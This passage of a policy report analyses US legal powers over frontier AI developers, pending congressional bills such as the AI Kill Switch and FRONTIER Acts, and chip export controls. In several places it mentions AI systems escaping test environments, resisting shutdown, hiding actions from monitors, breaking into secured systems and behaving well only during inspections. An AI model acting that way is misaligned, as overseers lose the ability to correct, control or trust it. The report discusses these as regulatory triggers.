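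Officials could use the same power in a more orderly way. The Mayer Brown lawyers suggest publishing a temporary control that describes the models of concern by their technical features, so that every developer would know what was covered. But the act covers only exports, however broadly officials define them, so it gives the department no authority over an American company's sale to an American customer.

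Emergency economic powers have a similar limit. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad, and then block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president could use this power to block a sale to a Chinese company or a foreign investor's stake in a developer. The act is poorly suited to stopping an American developer from selling a dangerous model to American customers. It also protects the exchange of information and informational materials, and judges relied partly on this protection when they stopped Trump from banning TikTok in 2020.

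The Defense Production Act applies inside the country, but its powers mostly concern production. Title I lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president might use it to claim a developer's computing capacity for the government, which could delay a launch, though that would stretch a law meant for shortages. The Act does not clearly let the president forbid a sale.

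Section 705, the information-gathering power behind Biden's reporting rule, is more promising. It lets officials require reports, issue subpoenas and inspect records. Long before a model's release, they could use it to ask what the model can do, how the company tested it and whether it had ever escaped its test environment. This would largely close the gap that the June order leaves around models in internal use. But the section gives officials no power to act on what they learn. The maximum penalty for refusing is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and only the prison term would worry the head of a frontier company. Section 705 is also among the parts of the act that expire unless Congress renews them.

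Some people would go further and treat AI research as the country treats nuclear weapons research. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. The government can ask a court to stop its publication, as it did in 1979 when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

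The Atomic Energy Act would apply to an AI model only if the model revealed nuclear weapons secrets. Under ordinary classification rules, officials can classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, which is normally not true of a company's model weights. Secrecy rules for AI like those for nuclear weapons would therefore need a new law. Such rules would also make it harder for outside researchers to find faults in the most dangerous systems.

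### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment is the most obvious constraint, but it is unclear how much of AI it covers. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

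Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, but nobody reads billions of weights, so the analogy to speech is weaker for weights. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. In other areas where officials review speech in advance, courts have required short deadlines and prompt access to a judge, neither of which the June letters offered. Research papers are plainly speech, so a secrecy law that covered them would face the hardest First Amendment challenge.

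A company that sells access to a model probably has a weaker free speech claim than one that publishes the weights, because officials can say they are restricting a service. The government's legal case is therefore probably strongest against selling access, the kind of release that is easiest to reverse.

Due process limits how officials act. Before the government takes away someone's property, it normally has to give notice, reasons and a chance to respond. In 2014 a federal appeals court applied this rule in a national security case. The government had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, and the court said Ralls should first have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. In a real emergency officials can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, so 90 minutes' notice isn't necessarily unlawful, but withholding reasons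 for weeks would be much harder to defend. A developer would also have to show that it had lost something it was entitled to. It owns its model, but it may have no settled right to sell it, particularly if a statute required approval for every sale.

The major questions doctrine is the limit most likely to stop an ambitious president. Under it, the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. In 2022 the Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to move power stations away from coal under an old clause of the Clean Air Act. In February 2026 it ruled that the 1977 emergency powers act did not authorise Trump's tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority invoked the doctrine.

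A general licensing system for frontier models would almost certainly fall under the major questions doctrine. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block one that lacked a plausible basis in statute, and the June order cites none. Export controls on models have a stronger legal basis, because Congress clearly meant the president to restrict exports of dangerous technology and judges tend to defer to him on foreign threats. They might defer less if the export restriction were a pretext for controlling domestic sales.

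### If a developer refuses

If an American company built a model that was very good at hacking and declined to show it to the government before selling access, the June order would give officials no authority to intervene. The NSA could test the model after launch like any other customer, and its director could designate the model a covered frontier model, but the designation has no legal consequences for a company that isn't taking part.

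If Section 705 were in force, officials could use it to demand the company's own test results. If they didn't like the results, the Commerce Department could send a letter like the one of 12 June. That would stop the foreign release, at least until a court decided whether remote access is an export.

It would stop the American release if the company couldn't tell citizens and permanent residents from its other users, as Anthropic couldn't on a Friday evening. A developer that expected this could prepare by selling only to customers who had proved they were citizens or permanent residents, and could then lawfully keep serving them. The table shows how far each power would reach.

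| Power | Foreign release | American release |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Cannot stop it | Cannot stop it |
| Export Control Reform Act | Can stop it, if remote access counts as an export | Stops it only if the company cannot separate its users |
| Emergency economic powers | Can probably stop it after a declared emergency | Cannot, unless a foreign party has an interest |
| Defense Production Act, first title | No clear power to stop it | Might delay it by claiming computing capacity |
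| Defense Production Act, Section 705 | Can demand information | Can demand information |
| Atomic Energy Act | Only if the model reveals nuclear weapons secrets | Only if the model reveals nuclear weapons secrets |

The company would find it harder to comply with the letter for its own staff than for its customers. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and those without permanent residence would need a licence to work on the model. Officials could send such a letter before any release, which makes export law the only existing power that could seriously disrupt work inside a laboratory. It would be a crude way to prevent a loss of control, because it would remove people based on their nationality and residence status, including some who work on safety, while everyone else could continue developing the model.

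Most companies would give in long before this point. A developer that refused and was willing to serve only verified American customers could probably launch in the US, and the president would have to rely on pressure or ask Congress for a law.

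## What Congress could enact and the votes it would need

Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would give officials power they now lack over American developers. Five proposals matter most, and none has passed either chamber. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, probably with changes.

### Two bills that could shut a model down

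Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. The bill applies to companies that offer such technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. They would have to keep the ability to cut off users and shut the system down, and would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

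The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown, but only after an incident. Incidents would include a system resisting being switched off, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company could appeal but would have to obey the order during the appeal. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, so a company at the revenue threshold could lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days. Other violations would cost up to $2 million a day.

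Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the more detailed *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on the same day. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, would have to report critical incidents, such as a loss of control or a theft of weights, to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

Bigger companies would have more duties. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. Every three months, it would also have to send officials a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and over $10 billion in spending would also need a government-licensed inspector to judge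 whether its precautions are good enough at least twice a year.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve the model helping to make a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A first order could last 45 days and, in an emergency, take effect without warning. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Violators would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

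This procedure would address most of the complaints about the June letter to Anthropic. The secretary would have to give reasons, show the company the evidence at a hearing and notify Congress within three days. But *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) confirms that these orders would become the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. A president could no longer use export law for that purpose, but could presumably still use it to keep a model away from foreign spies.

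The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This flaw would get worse as algorithms improve, because Congress would have to pass another law to cover any dangerous model built with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### Testing, reasonable care and a ban

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the oldest of the current bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, in September 2025. It uses the same computing threshold and assigns testing to the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers would have to take part in the testing and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would be liable for at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

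However, the bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model after an alarming result. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and it would have to prepare options, up to and including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely. After the summer's incidents, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The bill is still with the Senate Commerce Committee.

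Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, has been negotiating a different bill with John Thune and Ted Cruz. It revives one she and Thune introduced in 2023, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under the version described in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), developers would have to show they were taking reasonable care to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were still debating how the government could block a release and what part the courts would play. They would also have to define reasonable care, since the industry has few settled practices that a judge could use as a standard.

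*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that people close to the talks thought this was the only bill with a chance before 2027. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz has described the aim as preventing biological or nuclear catastrophes, which would leave out much of what people mean by loss of control.

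The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that they introduced it in both chambers in September.

It is hard to define what they want to ban. The criteria that Crowell & Moring list include a system's ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Current models already do the first, and OpenAI's agents did the second in July. A ban triggered by any one of these abilities would therefore cover products already on sale. If the ban required all three, officials might be unable to enforce it until a system could resist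 being shut down, which would be very late.

The table compares the other four proposals, which would give new powers to existing departments.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What they could order | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident involving a covered system | Homeland security secretary | Cut off users or shut the system down | Up to $20 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Suspend development, release or internal use | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison |
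| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Energy secretary | Testing and access to weights | At least $1 million a day |
| Klobuchar proposal | Lack of reasonable care | Commerce secretary, perhaps with the courts | Proof of care, audits, perhaps a block on release | Under negotiation |

Other members have narrower ideas. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Ro Khanna plans a bill to bar recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, until the government has safeguards in place.

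### A model that never leaves the company

The June executive order does not cover a model that an American developer uses internally but does not sell, even if the model meets every computing threshold and the developer finds that it can break into almost any network. Yet a loss of control could easily begin with a developer using such a model to write code and design its successor.

Only the FRONTIER Act clearly gives officials both the information and the power to intervene. The developer's quarterly summary should mention the danger. At the largest companies, the licensed inspector would also have to examine internal use and report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the work. But a start-up that had spent billions and sold nothing would have to file only incident reports, because the requirement for quarterly summaries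 depends on revenue. The secretary could still order it to stop if somebody told him about the model. A model that behaves well during every inspection and hides what it would do later is a harder problem, because the inspector might have nothing to report.

The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't make clear whether it covers a model that no third party can use and that has earned no revenue. If the bill's tests apply to each model separately, the model is exempt. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets the bill roughly this way. But the text could also mean that a company qualifies through the models it already sells, and then has duties for every sufficiently expensive system it has. This reading makes more sense, because the first would exempt every new model until it had earned $500 million in an earlier year. A company could still argue for the first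 reading in court, and a developer with no products is exempt under both.

Homeland Security could close the gap itself, because the bill requires it to update its definitions within 90 days and to consider covering developers whose work could advance dangerous capabilities. But the department still could not order a shutdown before an incident, and incidents during structured testing don't count. That exclusion might exempt a repeat of the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal evaluation.

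Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could demand a hidden model's weights. But the developer would not have to disclose that the model exists, a weakness that MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* points out. The department also could not stop the developer from using the model, because the bill's prohibition applies only when a model leaves its developer's custody.

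The Klobuchar proposal might require reasonable care inside the company, but the power under discussion is to block releases. Sanders's ban would apply if the model met the definition of superintelligence. His pause would probably stop work on the successor even if it didn't.

### Whether federal law should replace state law

Three states have acted before Congress. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 all require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, a duty that the FRONTIER Act copies. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois legislators passed their bill shortly before Obernolte and Trahan published their first federal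 draft in June.

That draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted, or overridden, state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three states' frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought the preemption would make it do more harm than good.

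The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, has no three-year limit. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, enforce general consumer law and decide which AI systems their own agencies buy. The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit because it is ambiguous. It could mean only obligations that states add later, which would leave California's law in force, or any obligation that goes beyond the federal one.

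There is a reasonable case for one national standard. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone, and fifty reporting systems would waste the time of the few people who understand the risks. Lieu accepts that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter rules than the federal standard.

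Safety groups instead want a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and others asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits that would leave stronger state laws in place. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

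Trahan has since moved towards the safety groups. On 19 November she published an outline that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would also set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

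Preempting state AI laws without federal safeguards has little support in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But preemption is probably the most valuable thing Democrats can offer Republicans and the industry in exchange for real federal powers.

Whether that would be a good trade depends on who holds the powers. California's law does not let officials suspend a model, so the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be a large gain if the commerce secretary were willing to use them. If not, the country could lose working state rules and get very little in return. Trahan's original bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general sue companies that break the federal reporting and inspection rules, though they could not issue emergency orders.

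### Four Republicans, or forty-two

Democrats came out of the midterms with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, counting the independents who vote with them. The table assumes that every member votes and no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
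| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A filibuster prevents a Senate vote by keeping debate open. Four Republicans could end one, and Hawley, Thune, Cruz and Kennedy have already sponsored or negotiated bills on frontier AI. But Hawley wants compulsory government testing, while Kennedy wants companies to control the off switch. A bill that all four supported would probably be narrow, and one as strict as Sanders's would need votes from other senators.

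Cruz is still somewhat open to a deal. After the election, he said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, WFTV reports. So sixty votes for a modest law on testing or incident reporting look achievable.

Trump's veto is a much bigger obstacle. In September he said existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he wouldn't sign new rules. Overriding a veto would take the votes of 42 Republicans across the two chambers, about 18 percent of the party's House members and a quarter of its senators. The FRONTIER Act, the most developed of the bipartisan bills, had 11 co-sponsors in mid-November, counting both parties.

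Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but they would gain little while Trump could veto whatever they passed. They might do better by giving him a reason to sign. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats could try to align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework from March, whose goals include protecting children, limiting electricity costs and preventing censorship. Those measures don't address dangerous models, but they could be part of a package that does.

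Lieu, who has just won the fourth-ranking post in the House Democratic leadership, wants the current Congress to pass his kill switch bill in its last weeks, before January. Kennedy thought in September that passing an AI bill in those weeks would probably be impossible.

### Bills the president needs

Members of Congress can attach measures to bills that have to pass every year, usually the annual defence policy act. Lawmakers are already trying to add chip restrictions to this year's act. A president who dislikes one provision has to accept it or veto the whole act. Trump vetoed the defence act in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Republicans who would not have overridden his veto of a separate technology bill did so here because the act supported the armed forces.

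Adding AI measures to the defence act works best when they are small and party leaders can agree on them, since the act also needs 60 Senate votes. A mandatory incident report would be easier to add than a licensing system. Congress could also renew Section 705 of the Defense Production Act with explicit wording on AI. That would strengthen the legal basis for demanding information about internal models, but a president could decline to use the power. A reporting duty written into the statute would apply without a president's decision to invoke it.

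Congress could also act through spending bills. The $100 million a year that Obernolte estimates for CAISI is tiny by federal standards, and a president would be unlikely to shut down a department over it. Congress could also forbid the administration to spend money on a policy Congress opposes, though Trump would have to sign that too. Reconciliation, a special budget procedure, avoids the filibuster, but its provisions must mainly concern taxes and spending. Democrats could use it to pay for inspectors or tax large training runs, though the president could veto the bill. They almost certainly could not use it to give the government power to block models.

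### Subpoenas

Committees can investigate without the president's consent. From January, Democratic chairs will control the hearings and can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or produce documents. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, suggested on election night that his party would issue many of them. Lau and colleagues list the companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects Democrats plan to investigate.

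Congress could use subpoenas to learn about unreleased models long before any of these bills took effect. A committee could ask each frontier developer to list its most capable unreleased models, say what it uses them for, and hand over the test results. It could also question safety staff under oath and demand the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models. The Senate could hold up Trump's nominees until the White House responded, because confirming them takes a majority.

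The companies would probably cooperate up to a point, since defying Congress in public would hurt their reputations. If one refused to comply with a subpoena, a committee could ask its chamber to hold the company in contempt, but the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. Either chamber could also go to court to enforce the subpoena, though that can take months or years. Officials would be harder to compel, because the president can claim executive privilege over their advice to him.

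Committees would also need people who can judge whether a reassuring test result is meaningful. Their staffs are small, and companies can send them more documents than they can review. If investigators found a model they considered dangerous, they could publish the evidence and put pressure on its developer, but they could not order the company to shut it down.

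## Controls on advanced chips

Governments can count advanced chips in a way they cannot count copies of a model, because few companies make the chips. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that even the memory used in high-end AI chips comes from a handful of suppliers. Most of the chips go to a few very large buyers. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its data do not cover every owner and presumably omit smuggled chips.

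### How a licence works and how buyers avoid needing one

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls. Before shipping an advanced AI chip, the seller has to check where it is going, who will use it and who owns that user. A company that is based in China or has a Chinese parent can receive the chip only under a licence. The same rule applies to anyone who wants to pass the chip on later.

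Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but American law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. BIS can also put a company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that officials then refuse licences by default.

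Smugglers buy servers legally in one country and move them to China. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Shell companies hide the real buyer from the seller, who sees only an order from, say, a new firm in Singapore. Scott Bessent has publicly questioned whether Nvidia did enough to avoid selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies" (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

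Chinese developers could also rent time on advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres. A 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether selling that entity time on the chips counted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, and much of the computing went to Chinese customers over the internet.

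### From the H200 decision to the rule on renting

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had thought the president supported the stricter plan they were preparing. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce* reports that the policy changed suddenly after Huang called Trump.

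By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China, but the records end in May, so they don't show whether any chips shipped before the halt.

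The administration tightened policy in November, after the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a big Nvidia customer in Singapore, to be a Chinese intelligence asset who was close to Huang. Within four weeks it had restricted overseas rental and blacklisted Megaspeed. Lawyers had long expected a rental rule, and Bessent's department had wanted Megaspeed blacklisted for months, so the scandal probably hastened both steps more than it caused them.

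The rental rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the sender knows it will supply a significant amount of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country, such as Russia or Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Tencent's H200 approval was for 200 times that number of chips.

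Exporters have to ask data centres who their customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. The rule also applies after chips are delivered, so a Malaysian operator that starts renting to a Chinese developer next year will need a licence then. Operators that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see, is exempt.

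The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers the risk of diversion unusually high. American companies are exempt from this requirement if they report their shipments. The rule formally cancels Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced and that would also have controlled exports of model weights.

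The threshold has obvious loopholes. It applies to one data centre, or to several that share work, so a developer might rent 700 chips at each of five unconnected sites. Like the June letter to Anthropic, the rule also raises legal doubt about whether remote access counts as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to settle the matter. BIS now says the 2023 rule always prohibited these rentals, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice.

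Enforcement may be a bigger problem than the law. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as evidence of a split within the government. BIS, which apparently wanted the rule least, now has to decide the licence applications.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Since 2024, American investigators have been examining whether it also diverted chips to China. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

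The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Commerce took another seventeen months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. According to the account Lau and colleagues cite, Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department had not added any company to the list since October 2025.

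The 23 November listing also named six other companies in Southeast Asia. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, report that one is a unit of Alibaba, which denies diverting restricted chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would do almost nothing because it lacked the usual footnote covering foreign-made chips. BIS replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS seems to be right, since a separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide. But a blacklist blocks only future purchases, and Megaspeed had already bought billions of dollars of equipment.

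### Three bills in the defence act

Congress may soon go further than the administration. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve adding three chip bills to the annual defence act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not passed the act as of 5 December, but VietnamPlus, in *Châu Âu lo ngại tác động từ dự luật của Mỹ*, expects a final vote before the holidays. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

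The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, so the bill as Eastland describes it would apparently let the administration keep licensing H200 sales.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require tracking of the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would give American allies 150 days to align their export rules with those of the US or face American restrictions on their companies. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the Match Act unnecessary on 4 December and said each country should set its own export policy. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced machines, expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come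 from China. Negotiators have softened one provision so that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China, rather than being banned from doing so.

A year ago Nvidia, with White House backing, got a milder bill removed from the same annual act. That bill would have given American customers first claim on chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. This time, Mint reports, the White House has signalled that it will support some of the measures.

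### How far behind China is

China has far less computing power for AI than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71 percent of the world's total, which leaves 29 percent for China and all other owners combined.

National totals can mislead, though, because American chips are divided among many companies. In an earlier estimate, the AI Futures Project gave the United States about five times China's compute but expected China to be only three to six months behind. It put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. A single national project with two-thirds of China's chips would have about as much compute as OpenAI.

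The gap in what the models can do is much smaller than the gap in hardware. Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by between four and fourteen months, with an average of seven. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports only a 2.7 percent gap between the best American and Chinese models, even though private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States. The two findings are compatible because a model seven months behind can score almost as well on tests that the leading models have nearly mastered.

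It is hard to say how much of the lag export controls caused, since nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done without them. The best evidence that the controls hurt is how hard Chinese companies have worked to get around them. Alibaba would have had less reason to rent so much Nvidia equipment in Southeast Asia if it could have bought the same chips for use at home. The controls have probably made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but they have not produced a US lead of several years. They might have done more if renting had been clearly illegal from the start.

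### The case against the controls

Huang argues that it is better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees merit in this. A developer that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker products. If Washington blocks those sales, the developer's money pays for Huawei's next generation of chips, and the United States loses both the revenue and its influence over what China builds.

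This is a reasonable worry, but China was subsidising its own chip industry years before the first controls on AI chips in 2022, and would probably not have stopped just because it could buy Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies that buy American chips can also train better models now, whereas a stronger Huawei is some years away. Huang's argument is strongest against a policy that bans chip sales but lets China buy the machines for making chips. Supporters of the Match Act want to restrict both, though they need the Dutch and Japanese governments to cooperate, willingly or under pressure.

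The controls might also make an agreement with China harder to reach, though Marsh is unsure whether they help or hurt. If the United States wants a deal and China is stalling, the prospect of losing the race gives China a reason to negotiate. But if China already wants a deal, a bigger American lead could persuade Washington that it doesn't need one. People at the AI Futures Project disagree about which effect matters more, and Marsh leaves export controls out of his main recommendations.

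Barnett warns that enough unrecorded chips could also make any later agreement impossible to check. A licensed sale to Tencent leaves a record of the buyer and the number of chips, but a smuggled server may leave none. Better records alone would be a weak reason to sell China hundreds of thousands of chips. Still, controls that are easy to evade may leave governments knowing less about where the chips are, without keeping many of them out of China.

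### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record the owner and location of every AI chip above a certain power. Marsh thinks the United States could start one without anyone's agreement. Large data centres give off a lot of heat, so intelligence agencies should be able to find a high proportion of the world's compute. Within the United States, officials could demand the information under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, if the Act is in force. China could keep its own registry, and the two governments could later compare them.

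The November rule already creates a small part of this. American companies that use its exemption in the five high-risk countries must report monthly which chips went where, how many, and to whom. Extending this requirement to all large sales would be a modest step, and useful even without a treaty. Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder, especially any at secret military sites.

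A registry entry can be false, so officials also need a way to check where chips are. In one proposed method, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds cannot be more than about 600 kilometres away. A chip registered in Singapore but moved to Beijing could not answer a server in Singapore that quickly.

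Nvidia and other companies had said, through an industry group, that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which can report the location of chips for government audits. This makes it much harder to argue that the Chip Security Act's requirements are infeasible. However, a location check cannot show who is renting a chip or what they are doing with it. Megaspeed's chips would have passed while Alibaba used them in a Southeast Asian data centre. Monitoring how chips are used takes different tools, which matter mainly for a treaty.

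### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

All these measures rely on dangerous models needing a lot of chips. Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing, and Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would, in two years, take about 10²⁵ at the low rate (10²⁶ ÷ 9) and about 3 × 10²² at the high one (10²⁶ ÷ 3,600).

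The table shows how long such a model would take to train on 750 H100 chips, roughly the number a Chinese company can rent at one data centre before the new rule applies. It assumes that each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40 percent of its maximum.

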